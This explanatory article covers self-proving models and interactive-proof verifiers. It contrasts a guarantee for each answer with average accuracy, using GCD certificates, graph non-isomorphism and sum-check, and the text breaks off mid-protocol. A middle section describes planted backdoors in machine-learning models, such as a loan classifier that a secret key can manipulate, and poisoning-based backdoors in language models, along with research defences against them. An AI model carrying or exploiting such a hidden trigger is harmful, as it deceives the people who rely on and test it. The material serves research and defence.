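# Self-proving models: a guarantee for each answer versus accuracy on average

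## Whether one particular answer can be trusted

A self-proving model is a machine-learning model that answers a question and then proves to a verifier, a separate checking program written by people, that the answer is correct. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) defined such models in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* and gave two methods for training them. They started from the problem that developers usually measure accuracy averaged over many questions, while a user usually wants to know whether the answer to one question is right.

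They illustrate the mismatch with Bob, a student preparing for an algebra exam, who asks a large language model a question he cannot solve. The model answers 42. Bob has read that it scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions with known answers. Should he believe this answer? The 90% is only an illustration and is now low, since Kim, Gu and colleagues list models with perfect scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. But a higher score would not solve Bob's problem, because he still could not tell whether the model had answered his own question correctly.

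Bob could ask the model to explain its answer, but Amit and colleagues warn that it may explain a wrong answer persuasively or fail to prove a right one convincingly. Either way, Bob has to judge an argument in a subject where he can't rely on his own judgement. A proof would help him if something other than Bob could check it, using a procedure that rejects wrong arguments even when they are persuasive.

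### Ground truth, inputs and accuracy

The *ground truth*, written F*, is the function that gives the correct output F*(x) for each input x. One example in Amit and colleagues is prime counting, where x is a whole number below a billion and F*(x) is the number of primes up to and including x. So F*(10) = 4, because the primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7. In the basic version of the theory, each input has exactly one correct output and all other outputs are equally wrong, so for x = 10 an answer of 5 is as wrong as an answer of 5,000.

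A ground truth can be definite but hard to find. In *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT, Paradise (2026), who co-wrote the original paper, points out that F* may take a great deal of computation on some inputs, and that the people training a model may know F* only through a collection of solved examples. Bob similarly doesn't know the correct answer to his question, though one exists.

The *input distribution*, μ, describes which inputs turn up and how often. In the lecture, Paradise identifies it with "nature", which nobody can write down but which we can collect samples from. In an experiment, researchers can choose it. Amit and colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. They picked the numbers between 1 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale, so a number between 10 and 100 came up about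 as often as one between 1,000 and 10,000, although the second range is a hundred times wider.

*Correctness*, α, is then ordinary average accuracy with its assumptions spelled out. A model is α-correct with respect to μ if

Pr[y = F*(x)] ≥ α,

where x is an input from μ and y is the model's output on x. Two sources of chance enter this probability. One is the choice of input. The other is the model itself, which generates its text partly at random and may answer the same question differently on two occasions. With plain training on solved examples, the small GCD model gave the right divisor 99.8% of the time. If the benchmark is a fair sample of the questions students ask, Bob's model has an α of about 0.9.

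### Prover and verifier

The other two roles come from the theory of proofs. A *prover* is whatever tries to get a claim accepted, and nobody has to trust it. In a self-proving model, the prover is the model itself, which first gives an output and then answers the verifier's questions about it. The *verifier* is a program that accepts or rejects the claim. It has to be fast, and in particular faster than computing the answer from scratch, since otherwise one could do that instead of using the model. Someone writes it by hand for one particular ground truth, so a verifier for GCDs can't check prime counts. Amit and colleagues call it the "anchor of trust" and have in mind a simple algorithm running on a machine that the user has reason to rely on.

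In one worked example, a prover, Paul, tells a verifier, Veronica, that the GCD of 212 and 159 is 53. Veronica could run Euclid's algorithm herself, but that would repeat Paul's work. Instead, she asks Paul for two integers, and he sends 1 and −1. She multiplies the first by 212 and the second by 159, adds the results, and gets 53, the number Paul claimed. She then confirms that 53 divides 212 (four times) and 159 (three times), and accepts his answer.

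This is enough to show that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. It divides both numbers, and any number that divides both must also divide their difference, which is 53, so no common divisor can be larger. The same reasoning works for any pair of numbers and any two multipliers that pass the check.

Now suppose Paul makes a false claim. If he says 51, Veronica rejects it at once, because 51 does not divide 212. If he says 1, it passes the division test, because 1 divides both numbers. But Paul must also give multipliers for 212 and 159 that make the products add up to 1. Any sum formed this way is a multiple of 53, so he cannot find such multipliers, however clever he is or however long he searches. Veronica can check his claim without having to trust him, using only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions.

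### Most inputs, or every input

There are then two quite different things one might tell Bob:

- On most inputs drawn from μ, the model's output is right.
- For every input, the verifier catches a wrong output.

Average accuracy and the guarantee for each answer concern different things, so neither is a stronger version of the other. Average accuracy describes the model, and the usual evidence for it is a test on sample questions. The guarantee describes the verifier, and the evidence is a mathematical argument about how the verifier works, like the one above about common divisors. That argument covers pairs of numbers with hundreds of digits, even if no test set ever contained them. It also covers every possible prover, including one that has read the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power.

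Not every verifier is certain to catch a wrong answer. Amit and colleagues write in their abstract that the verifier detects all incorrect outputs, but in their introduction they make the more careful claim that it rejects a wrong answer "with high probability over the interaction". Some verifiers, Veronica among them, never accept a wrong answer. Others pick their questions at random and can, rarely, accept one. That small chance of error comes from the verifier's own random choices, and the limit on it applies to whichever question Bob has typed in. The 10% in Bob's benchmark figure, in contrast, is spread over questions in some unknown way, so his question may be one on which the model nearly always fails.

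However, the second statement depends only on the verifier. It would hold even if the model printed random numbers, because the verifier would still reject the wrong ones. A model can also be right without being able to prove it. The small GCD model with 99.8% accuracy had learned to output divisors but not the multipliers that Veronica needs, so she would have had nothing to check. The definition of a self-proving model therefore also requires the model to get its own answers accepted sufficiently often. This requirement is again an average over μ, whereas the protection against wrong answers holds for every input.

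### Where the idea came from

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the prover and the verifier in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985). Computer scientists already had a formal account of proofs that can be written in a book and checked quickly. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to capture proofs that can be "explained in class", where listeners interrupt with questions. Their verifier is a fast program that may toss coins, and their prover has unlimited computing power. They note that the verifier only needs to trust its own coins and does not need to trust or even know the prover.

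Their first example shows what the verifier gains by asking questions. A number is a square modulo m if it is the remainder left when some square number is divided by m. For instance, 1, 2 and 4 are squares modulo 7, and 3 is not. Suppose a prover claims that some number x is not a square modulo m, where m is so large that the verifier cannot work this out. The verifier secretly picks a random number r and tosses a coin. It sends r² on heads and x times r² on tails (in both cases only the remainder modulo m), and the prover must say how the coin landed. If the claim is true, r² is a square and x times r² is not, so a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If the claim is false, both are squares and the prover cannot tell them apart, so it can only guess. A false claim survives n rounds with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, which is less than one in a million for twenty rounds. The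 journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), records that László Babai independently arrived at a related scheme. In Babai's version the prover sees the verifier's coin tosses.

A second line of work began with faulty software. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1989) asked how to check a program's output on a given input, rather than prove the whole program correct in advance. Mori and Itoh, in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, describe this as an application of interactive proofs in which the suspect program is the prover. Blum and Kannan mostly took programs as they were, but later researchers wanted programs to supply evidence with each answer. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) wrote that they knew of more than a hundred algorithms that do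 this, and presented over a dozen. The extended Euclidean algorithm, which produces the two multipliers that Paul sent to Veronica, is one of them.

McConnell and colleagues describe how two of them, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, came to this view. In 1991 LEDA, a software library the two maintained, gained a program that tests whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. The algorithm was well known and proven correct. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. It took them some days to find the programming mistake. The program had always supplied a drawing for planar networks, but it gave users nothing to check when the answer was "non-planar". Users had accepted that answer because they knew the algorithm was sound. Mehlhorn and Näher then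 changed the program so that, for any non-planar network, it also identifies one of two small patterns within the network that cannot be drawn without crossings.

Bob is in much the same position as the LEDA users, whom McConnell and colleagues described as "at the mercy of the program". But the designer of a certifying algorithm can prove that it always delivers its evidence, so the user never sees a rejection if the program has no mistakes. Nobody can prove this of a language model, because its behaviour comes from training. A theory of self-proving models therefore has to allow for a prover that often succeeds but sometimes fails. Neither older line of work had needed to describe such a prover.

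Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser (a co-author of the 1985 paper), Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum released their preprint in May 2024. Other researchers had already trained models to write proofs for Lean, Coq and Metamath, which are programs that check formal mathematics, and the preprint counts those models as self-proving for particular proof systems. Amit and colleagues added a general definition of self-proving models and training methods that do not depend on any one proof system. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Hammond and Adam-Day describe self-proving models as concurrent work. They train their own verifier, and consider it a limitation that self-proving models rely on hand-crafted ones. Hand-crafted verifiers do restrict the range of questions, but they also make the "every input" statement provable, because a person can analyse their code.

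The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, under a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. A worst-case guarantee holds for every input, while an average-case guarantee holds on average over inputs drawn from a distribution.

One of the two training methods rewards a model whenever the verifier accepts. By then, a related method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, was much better known, and it is now a common way to train language models to reason. Amit and colleagues present it as an implementation of their own method, which they call RLVF, and speak of wide adoption. Paradise's lecture outline says "RLVF adoption (sort of)", which seems more accurate. Checking answers during training can raise a model's accuracy, but Bob still has only a statement about most inputs unless a verifier also checks the answer he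 receives. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same distinction between most work in this area, which uses verification to train a model, and self-proving models, which interact with a verifier each time they answer.

Bob could then run a program on his answer, 42, and see either "accept" or "reject". He still could not solve the question himself, and he probably could not follow the proof. Someone else would have had to write the verifier, decide what it counts as a correct answer, and show that it never accepts a wrong one. What does a guarantee about every input give someone who cannot check the answer independently?

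## What an accuracy figure says about a single input

Without a verifier, Bob can rely only on the accuracy figure. Developers usually measure accuracy with a *held-out test*, a set of questions with known answers that they kept out of the model's training data. Suppose they draw 3,000 such questions at random from μ, and the model answers every one correctly. What can Bob conclude about his own question?

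### A perfect score on 3,000 questions

Let p = 1 − α be the model's average error. If the developers draw n questions independently, the model gets them all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, that is about 5%. A model with a higher average error would be even less likely to get a perfect score, so a perfect score on 3,000 questions gives 95% confidence that the average error is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, this limit is 3/n, so a limit of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 questions without a mistake.

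This conclusion requires no knowledge of how the model works, and it holds whatever μ is. But it concerns an average. If e(x) is the probability that the model answers the input x wrongly, and μ(x) is the share of all questions that x makes up, then

p = Σ μ(x) e(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs. Now suppose that one algebra question makes up a millionth of all questions, that the model always gets it wrong, and that it never errs on anything else. Its average error is one in a million, a thousand times smaller than the limit. A test of 3,000 random questions would miss the bad question 99.7% of the time. Yet anyone who asks that question gets a wrong answer every time.

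No single term in the formula can be larger than the whole sum, so e(x) is at most p/μ(x), and this limit is all Bob can learn about x from the average. If p is 0.1% and x makes up 1% of all questions, the model gets x wrong at most 10% of the time. If x makes up less than 0.1% of all questions, as Bob's question with its particular numbers almost certainly does, the limit is above 100% and he learns nothing about x.

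If Bob knew only that his question came from μ, 99.9% would be the right probability for him to put on the answer being correct. But he asked the model because he could not solve the problem himself, so his question is probably harder than average, and he doesn't know how accurate the model is on questions that hard.

### Mistakes that cluster

If a model's mistakes were random and equally unlikely on every question, Bob could ask several times and take the most common answer. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that mistakes often follow a different pattern. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by varying the names and numbers. They then collected between 16 and 40 answers to every version from each of three small models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and took majority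 votes among the answers.

In one template, someone mixes sugar and water in a given ratio, and the model has to work out the amount of sugar. Versions in which the water term of the ratio was 1 accounted for 86% of Qwen's failures on this template. Qwen repeatedly added an unnecessary conversion from cups to teaspoons. In a template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures came from versions with the fraction 2/7. In one of these, it calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In another template, 81% of Gemini's failures came from versions with an area of 35, and it repeatedly got 35 times 43 wrong.

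Majority voting made the clusters sharper because it removes occasional mistakes but leaves those that a model makes nearly every time. If Bob asked the same question repeatedly, he would become more confident in those persistent wrong answers.

These three cases are among the most striking. On another template, Gemini failed 2.59% of the time, with failures spread much more evenly. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to analyse, and they did not test large models. But they found clusters in most of the combinations they examined, and the clusters tended to be tighter where failures were rarer. A more accurate model may therefore make fewer but more predictable mistakes.

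Models with nearly perfect scores can also fail at quite different rates. On one template, gpt-oss and Qwen were both more than 99.9% accurate, but gpt-oss failed 254 times in a million and Qwen 614 times. Even when a model made no mistakes in a million samples, the researchers could conclude only that it fails at most about five times in a million. They could run tests this large because a computer can work out the right answer to every version of a template, but nobody has such an answer key for the questions people type.

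### When the questions change

The 3/n limit assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the test questions. Researchers call a change in this distribution *distribution shift*. Suppose a model answers all algebra questions correctly except those about inequalities, half of which it gets wrong. If inequalities make up 0.2% of the test, its average error is 0.1%. In the week before an exam on inequalities, they make up 40% of what students ask, and the average error rises to 20%, although the model hasn't changed. A shift like this can also reduce how often a self-proving model proves its answers, but it doesn't affect a guarantee that covers every input.

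Developers cannot solve this by making the test set enormous, because nobody could assemble billions of test queries with known answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a way to predict, from a much smaller set, how often a model will misbehave over billions of queries. The forecasts still depend on future queries resembling past ones, which the paper states only as a hope for many kinds of risk.

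### Confidence scores and prediction ranges

The model could give Bob a confidence score with each answer. Scores are *calibrated* if 90% of the answers with a score of 90% are right, and likewise for every other score. Calibration, like accuracy, is an average over a group of answers. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a score of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Scores that vary are more useful, because Bob can be careful with low-scoring answers. Still, among 1,000 answers with a calibrated score of 99%, about ten will be wrong, and all ten may be answers to the same sort of question.

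*Conformal prediction* has a stronger mathematical guarantee. It replaces a single answer with a range that is likely to contain the true one. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. In the simplest version, researchers fit a model to half of the past patients and measure its errors on the other half. They find the distance that about 95% of those errors fall within, and extend the range that far above and below each new prediction. A new patient from the same population is no more likely than the patients in the second half to have an unusually large error, so the range contains the true outcome at least 95% of the time, however poor the model is and whatever the population looks like.

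The 95% is an average over patients. Barber and colleagues point out that the ranges might be wrong for every patient under 25 and still reach 95% overall, provided that they are right for more than 95% of the other patients. If 4% of patients are under 25 and the ranges are right for 99% of the others, the overall figure is still about 95%.

Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, due to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, that rules out a useful guarantee for each patient separately. If a method guarantees 95% coverage at almost every input x, for every possible distribution of the data, then its ranges have infinite expected length at almost every x whose own probability is zero.

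This is because, for any patient x, a second population could be identical to the first except that patients extremely similar to x respond to the drug very differently. If this group is small enough, the data will almost certainly include nobody from it. The method then gets the same data from both populations and has to give the same range for x. But the guarantee covers both populations, so the range must usually include the different response too. The same argument works for any other response, however extreme, so the range has to include practically every value.

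Barber and colleagues then asked whether a weaker guarantee was achievable, namely 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude solution is to demand 99.5% coverage overall. The ranges then fail for at most 0.5% of all patients, and even if these all belong to one group of 10%, the ranges are right for 95% of that group. However, 99.5% ranges are usually much wider than 95% ranges. Barber and colleagues proved that, when no single input has a positive probability, no method can do essentially better than this crude solution. The smaller the groups, the closer the required overall coverage gets to 100%. Useful guarantees are possible for a limited collection of groups chosen in advance, such as men under 25. Bob could learn this way how well a model does on quadratic equations in general.

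A question typed into a language model is text and may have a small positive probability, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. But the reasoning still applies to any question too rare to appear in the data. The limit comes from learning everything from samples, which Veronica's check avoids by using a proof about all whole numbers.

### Mistakes that someone has planted

The mistakes so far were accidents. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest developer. A bank pays a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the model on records it kept back and finds it as accurate as the company promised. But the company has planted a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism controlled by a secret key. Anyone with the key can get a loan approved by making tiny changes to the application, for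 example to the last digits of the amount. The company can sell these changes as a service.

The researchers proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant such a backdoor in any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. Someone who can only run the model and does not have the key cannot, in any feasible amount of computing time, find even one input on which it differs from the honest version. The altered model therefore passes every efficient accuracy test that the honest version would pass. For two simpler types of model, they proved that a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who inspects the whole model and its training data. These results show what a developer could do and are not evidence that any particular developer has done it, but they mean that the bank cannot rule out a backdoor by testing for longer.

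It may still be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, we pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and use it again to add the two results. The u cancels out, so a fault that affects only the pair x and y no longer matters. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

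The method works because addition has a simple structure. The researchers extended it to models whose ground truth is close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. They also explain that it cannot work for every distribution and still take fewer resources than training a new model. Where it does work, the bank gets essentially the decision a clean model would have made. This removes the company's influence, but a clean model is also right only on average, so the bank still would not know whether a given decision was correct.

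Other results on removal depend on how the attacker inserted the backdoor. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) treat the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender with limited computing power. They found that defence can be easier than learning the task from scratch, but is impossible for types of model rich enough to support obfuscation (scrambling a program so that nobody can work out what it does).

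Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about attackers who act only through the labels on some training examples. The training process has to learn the attacker's secret rule from those labels, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same process. Experiments on four language models supported this. However, the defender first needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and the result does not cover backdoors inserted through the random choices made in training or through direct changes to the model, as the undetectable ones are.

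### Proving the accuracy figure

Suppose Bob distrusts the developer's accuracy figure itself. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how a model's owner can prove such a figure to a sceptic who lacks the resources for a full test. In a simple version, the sceptic draws 10,000 random inputs and asks the owner whether the model was right on each. The sceptic checks that the results match the claimed accuracy, then independently evaluates about 300 of the inputs, chosen at random. To raise the average by one percentage point, the owner would have to falsify at least 100 of the 10,000 results, and 300 random checks would catch at least one about 95% of the time. This saves a lot of work if each evaluation needs a human expert.

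Here the sceptic gets a mathematical guarantee even if the prover is dishonest, much as Veronica does with Paul, but the guarantee is about an average. If the owner falsifies one result, the 300 checks will miss it 97% of the time. The protocol has still worked, because the accuracy figure is off by only a hundredth of a percentage point, but that result is the only one that matters to a user who asks that question. Couteau and colleagues also apply their protocols to calibration, fairness between groups and harmlessness, which are averages too. They mention reported cases in which owners had fitted their models to a biased test distribution and the results did not carry over to other data, so even a correct proof may concern the wrong questions.

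### When an average is enough

An average is enough for many purposes. Paul Christiano, in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". We then care about how a system behaves on average over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Distribution shift is also less of a problem, because when the inputs change, developers retrain the system on the new inputs before its mistakes add up to much.

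Christiano makes this precise. Let ρ be the most that one decision can gain or lose, k the number of decisions that pass before developers can retrain the model, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that pursues the right aims throughout, to at most about ρk√T. If ρ is £1, k is 100 and T is a million, this comes to £100,000 (ignoring a constant factor), or 10p per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the average falls to 1p. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for simpler learning problems, and Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks. However, if a single decision can lose £10 million, the bound is too large to be reassuring.

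He adds that small decisions are not automatically safe. If people cannot understand what an AI system is doing, things may get worse through thousands of small steps that nobody recognises as mistakes. An average helps only if someone can measure it and notice when it falls.

Accuracy can also be a poor guide when the stakes are uneven. Suppose a company uses a model for a million decisions, and a mistake costs 10p to fix for every decision except one, where it costs £1 million. A model that gets 1,000 of the small decisions wrong is 99.9% accurate and costs the company £100, while a model that gets only the large decision wrong is 99.9999% accurate and costs it £1 million.

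Bob's practice question has low stakes, so he could reasonably accept an answer from a model that is right 99.9% of the time. But if an engineer asks the same model for one calculation that a bridge's safety depends on, the thousands of right answers other people received don't make up for a wrong answer.

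## How a verifier rules out false answers on every input

An engineer whose bridge depends on one calculation needs a guarantee for that calculation. A sound verifier provides this because it limits the chance of accepting a wrong answer on each individual input. Amit and colleagues adapted this definition of soundness from the theory of interactive proofs to models that answer questions.

### What a verifier has to guarantee

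The verifier is given an input x and a claimed output y. In each of R rounds, it sends the prover a query, and the prover sends back an answer that may depend on everything exchanged so far. After the last round, the verifier accepts or rejects y. Because the verifier may make random choices, it can reach different decisions about the same x and y in different runs.

Let ⟨V, P⟩(x, y) stand for the decision of a verifier V after an exchange with a prover P. Then V is a verifier for the ground truth F*, with *soundness error* s, if it meets two conditions:

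- *Completeness*: there is an honest prover P* such that, for every input x, Pr[⟨V, P*⟩(x, F*(x)) accepts] = 1.
- *Soundness*: for every prover P, every input x and every output y other than F*(x), Pr[⟨V, P⟩(x, y) accepts] ≤ s.

V must also run in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a program that rejects everything is perfectly sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

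In the soundness condition, V and s are fixed before anyone chooses a prover or a question. The prover's designer may therefore read V's code, use unlimited computing power and prepare for one particular question, but cannot know how V's coins will land, because V tosses them afterwards. The condition would be much weaker if it only required that, for every prover, some verifier catches it, because the verifier could then be chosen to suit the prover. A developer could meet that weaker condition with a checker that recognises the typical mistakes of this year's model, but next year's model might get past that checker.

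Soundness is therefore a property of the verifier alone. Amit and colleagues write P in this definition instead of P_θ, their symbol for a trained model, because the condition covers all possible provers. Retraining the model, replacing it or planting a backdoor in it doesn't change s. The source of y doesn't matter either, so Bob could take an answer from a friend and let the model try to prove it.

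Completeness guarantees only that some prover can always get the right answer accepted. Bob's model may not be that prover, and the guarantee doesn't cover a prover that is almost honest, so we can't infer from completeness how often a trained model will succeed.

Some definitions also let the verifier occasionally reject an honest prover. *MIP*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) describes a common version in which V accepts true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false claims with probability at most 1/3. The exact numbers hardly matter, because V can repeat the exchange many times and follow the majority outcome. Amit and colleagues require probability 1 for true claims, so an honest prover never fails because of V's coin tosses.

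### A certificate for the greatest common divisor

Veronica's check of Paul's GCD claim meets both conditions. She has two positive whole numbers, x₀ and x₁. Paul claims that their GCD is y and sends her two integers, z₀ and z₁. She accepts if y is a positive number that divides both x₀ and x₁, and

z₀x₀ + z₁x₁ = y.

In the earlier example, x₀ was 212, x₁ was 159, y was 53 and the multipliers were 1 and −1.

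To prove soundness, we need to show that any y that passes these tests is the GCD. Let d be any common divisor of x₀ and x₁, so that x₀ = da and x₁ = db for some whole numbers a and b. Then

y = z₀x₀ + z₁x₁ = d(z₀a + z₁b),

so d divides y. Since y is positive, d cannot be larger than y. This holds for every common divisor d, and y is itself a common divisor, so y is the greatest one.

A false claim can fail in two ways. If y is not a common divisor, it fails the division test, as 51 did for 212 and 159. If y is a common divisor but not the greatest, no multipliers produce it, because z₀x₀ + z₁x₁ is always a multiple of the GCD. For example, 1 divides both 92 and 78, but z₀ × 92 + z₁ × 78 is even for all integers z₀ and z₁, so Paul cannot make it equal 1.

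For completeness, Paul must always be able to find multipliers for the right answer. He can use Euclid's algorithm, which keeps dividing and taking remainders. For 92 and 78, it gives

92 = 1 × 78 + 14
78 = 5 × 14 + 8
14 = 1 × 8 + 6
8 = 1 × 6 + 2

and stops there, because 2 divides 6. Working backwards through these lines, Paul gets

2 = 8 − 6 = 2 × 8 − 14 = 2 × 78 − 11 × 14 = 13 × 78 − 11 × 92.

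The prover therefore claims that the GCD is 2 and sends the coefficients −11 for 92 and 13 for 78. The method works for every pair because the last nonzero remainder is always the GCD and each remainder is a combination of the two numbers before it.

Paul's two integers are a *certificate*, a proof that the prover sends in a single message and the verifier checks without asking questions. Veronica tosses no coins and never accepts a false claim, so s = 0. The definition requires s to be strictly between 0 and 1, but Veronica satisfies it for every such s.

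### Two graphs and a secret coin

Some claims have no known certificate that a fast program could check. A *graph* is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one gives the other. A ring of six points and two separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines meeting at every point. But they are not isomorphic, because the ring is in one piece and the triangles are not.

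If two graphs are isomorphic, Paul can send Veronica the relabelling, and she can compare the graphs line by line. If they aren't, he has to convince her that no relabelling works, and even with 20 points there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ to rule out. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that nobody knows a general, efficiently checkable certificate for non-isomorphism.

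There is, however, an interactive proof, which *Some Facets of Complexity Theory and Cryptography*, a tutorial, credits to Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson. Paul claims that two graphs, G₀ and G₁, are not isomorphic. Each round then has three steps:

1. Veronica secretly tosses a coin to choose G₀ or G₁.
2. She shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends Paul the result, H.
3. Paul says which graph H came from, and he passes the round if he is right.

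If the claim is true, H is isomorphic to only one of the two graphs. A prover with enough computing power can work out which one, so an honest Paul passes every round.

If the claim is false, some relabelling t turns G₀ into G₁. Each shuffle that turns G₁ into H then matches exactly one shuffle that turns G₀ into H, namely t followed by that shuffle. H is therefore equally likely to have come from either graph, so Paul can learn nothing about the coin from it. His guess is right with probability exactly 1/2, however much computing power he has.

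Veronica accepts only if Paul passes every round. As in the protocol for squares modulo m, each round halves a false claim's chance of success, so after 20 rounds that chance is 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

Shu and colleagues used this protocol in a benchmark where AI agents act as the prover. Their verifier sends 24 shuffled graphs at once, and they proved that a false claim passes with probability at most 1/2²⁴, less than one in 16 million, even if the prover studies all 24 together. In one pair, both graphs have 1,024 points and 47,616 lines, and 93 lines meet at every point, so simple counting cannot tell them apart. The agent must find a subtler difference, while the verifier only shuffles labels and compares 24 answers with its own record.

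The protocol depends on Paul not seeing how the coin lands. If he could see it, he would repeat the result back, and Veronica would accept a false claim every time. He must not see how she shuffled the labels either, because he could undo the shuffle and recognise the original graph. He may know her entire program, including that it tosses a fair coin, but not the outcome of the toss or the shuffle in this run.

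A different protocol does not need this secrecy. According to *The Power of Distributed Verifiers in Interactive Proofs* (2018), Goldwasser and Sipser found a general way to convert protocols with secret coins into protocols with public coins. Their method gives a two-round public-coin protocol for graph non-isomorphism.

In the public version, Veronica estimates how many differently labelled versions the two graphs have between them. A graph with n points and no symmetries has n! versions, the number of ways to order n things. If G₀ and G₁ are isomorphic, they share the same n! versions, and otherwise they have 2 × n! between them. Veronica openly picks a random condition that only a small share of all graphs satisfy, and asks Paul for a version of G₀ or G₁ that satisfies it. He succeeds more often if he has twice as many versions to choose from, so after enough attempts she can tell which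 case she is in. Knowing the condition doesn't help him cheat, because he cannot create more versions. But he must choose the two graphs before he learns the condition, or he could pick a pair that suits it.

Shu and colleagues use a similar method to prove that a circuit has many different possible outputs. Their verifier makes 128 attempts and accepts if at least 64 succeed. An honest prover has a less than one in 10 billion chance of failing this test by bad luck.

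### Can a false answer ever pass?

The verifier is certain to reject every false output only if s = 0, as it is for the GCD verifier. A single round of the graph protocol also satisfies the definition, with s = 1/2, but it lets a false claim through half the time. Bob therefore needs to know the value of s, not just that someone has proved the verifier sound.

The verifier can reduce the soundness error from s to at most sᵏ by running the whole exchange k times with new coins and accepting only if every run succeeds. An honest prover still passes every time. Both bounds apply to a single attempt by the prover, so someone who can submit the same false claim repeatedly has more chances of success.

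*iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) describes a model checker, a program that works out whether a system such as a digital circuit has a required property, for example that it can always return to its starting state. The program then proves its answer to a separate verifier. In the experiments, the chance of the verifier missing a wrong result never exceeded 2.54 × 10⁻⁷, about one in four million. Users can reduce this chance by running the check several times or doing the calculations with a larger prime number.

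### Why checking must cost less than solving

Euclid's algorithm runs in polynomial time, so under the formal definition Veronica could ignore Paul's certificate and run the algorithm herself, making Paul unnecessary. Amit and colleagues therefore add that the verifier should be more efficient than the honest prover. They measure efficiency by polynomial time, as is customary, and mention that one could limit the verifier's memory instead.

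Veronica's check takes five operations even for two 100-digit numbers, while Euclid's algorithm typically takes about 200 divisions, one after another. This is a modest reduction in work because a GCD is already easy to compute, so the certificate is mainly useful as a simple example.

The gap was much wider for Czerner and colleagues. They gave the prover up to 15 minutes for each problem, and the verifier never needed more than 3.6 seconds. The prover took between 1 and 2.8 times as long to produce the proof as to find the answer. Finding the answer took on average almost six times as long as with NuSMV, an established model checker that gives no such proof. Czerner and colleagues consider the extra time reasonable when somebody with a weak computer sends a problem to a powerful server they don't trust. Bob is in a similar position if he uses a company's model.

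### Checking more cases than anyone could go through

A verifier can even check claims about far more cases than it could examine one by one. To do this, interactive proofs turn logical statements into polynomials. Czerner and colleagues give the example of "x₁ or x₂", which becomes

x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the polynomial equals 1 when at least one of the variables is true and 0 when both are false. It also has values at other numbers, such as x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 7, and the verifier can use these values to expose a false claim.

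Suppose Paul claims to have counted how many settings of the variables make a formula true. For "x₁ or x₂", the right count is 3 out of 4, but he claims 4. Veronica could easily go through four settings, but a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰. The *sum-check protocol*, one of the protocols in the benchmark of Shu and colleagues, lets her remove one variable at a time:

1. Veronica asks for the polynomial in x₁ that results from adding up the cases x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The right one is x₁ + 1, and its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. Paul needs them to add up to 4, so he has to send a wrong polynomial, such as 2x₁ + 1.
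2. She picks a random number for x₁, say 5. Paul's polynomial gives 11, while the right one gives 6. He now has to defend the claim that, when x₁ is 5, the cases x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1 add up to 11.
3. She asks for the polynomial in x₂ when x₁ is 5. The right one is 5 − 4x₂. Paul needs the values at 0 and 1 to add up to 11, so he sends another wrong one, such as 5 + x₂.
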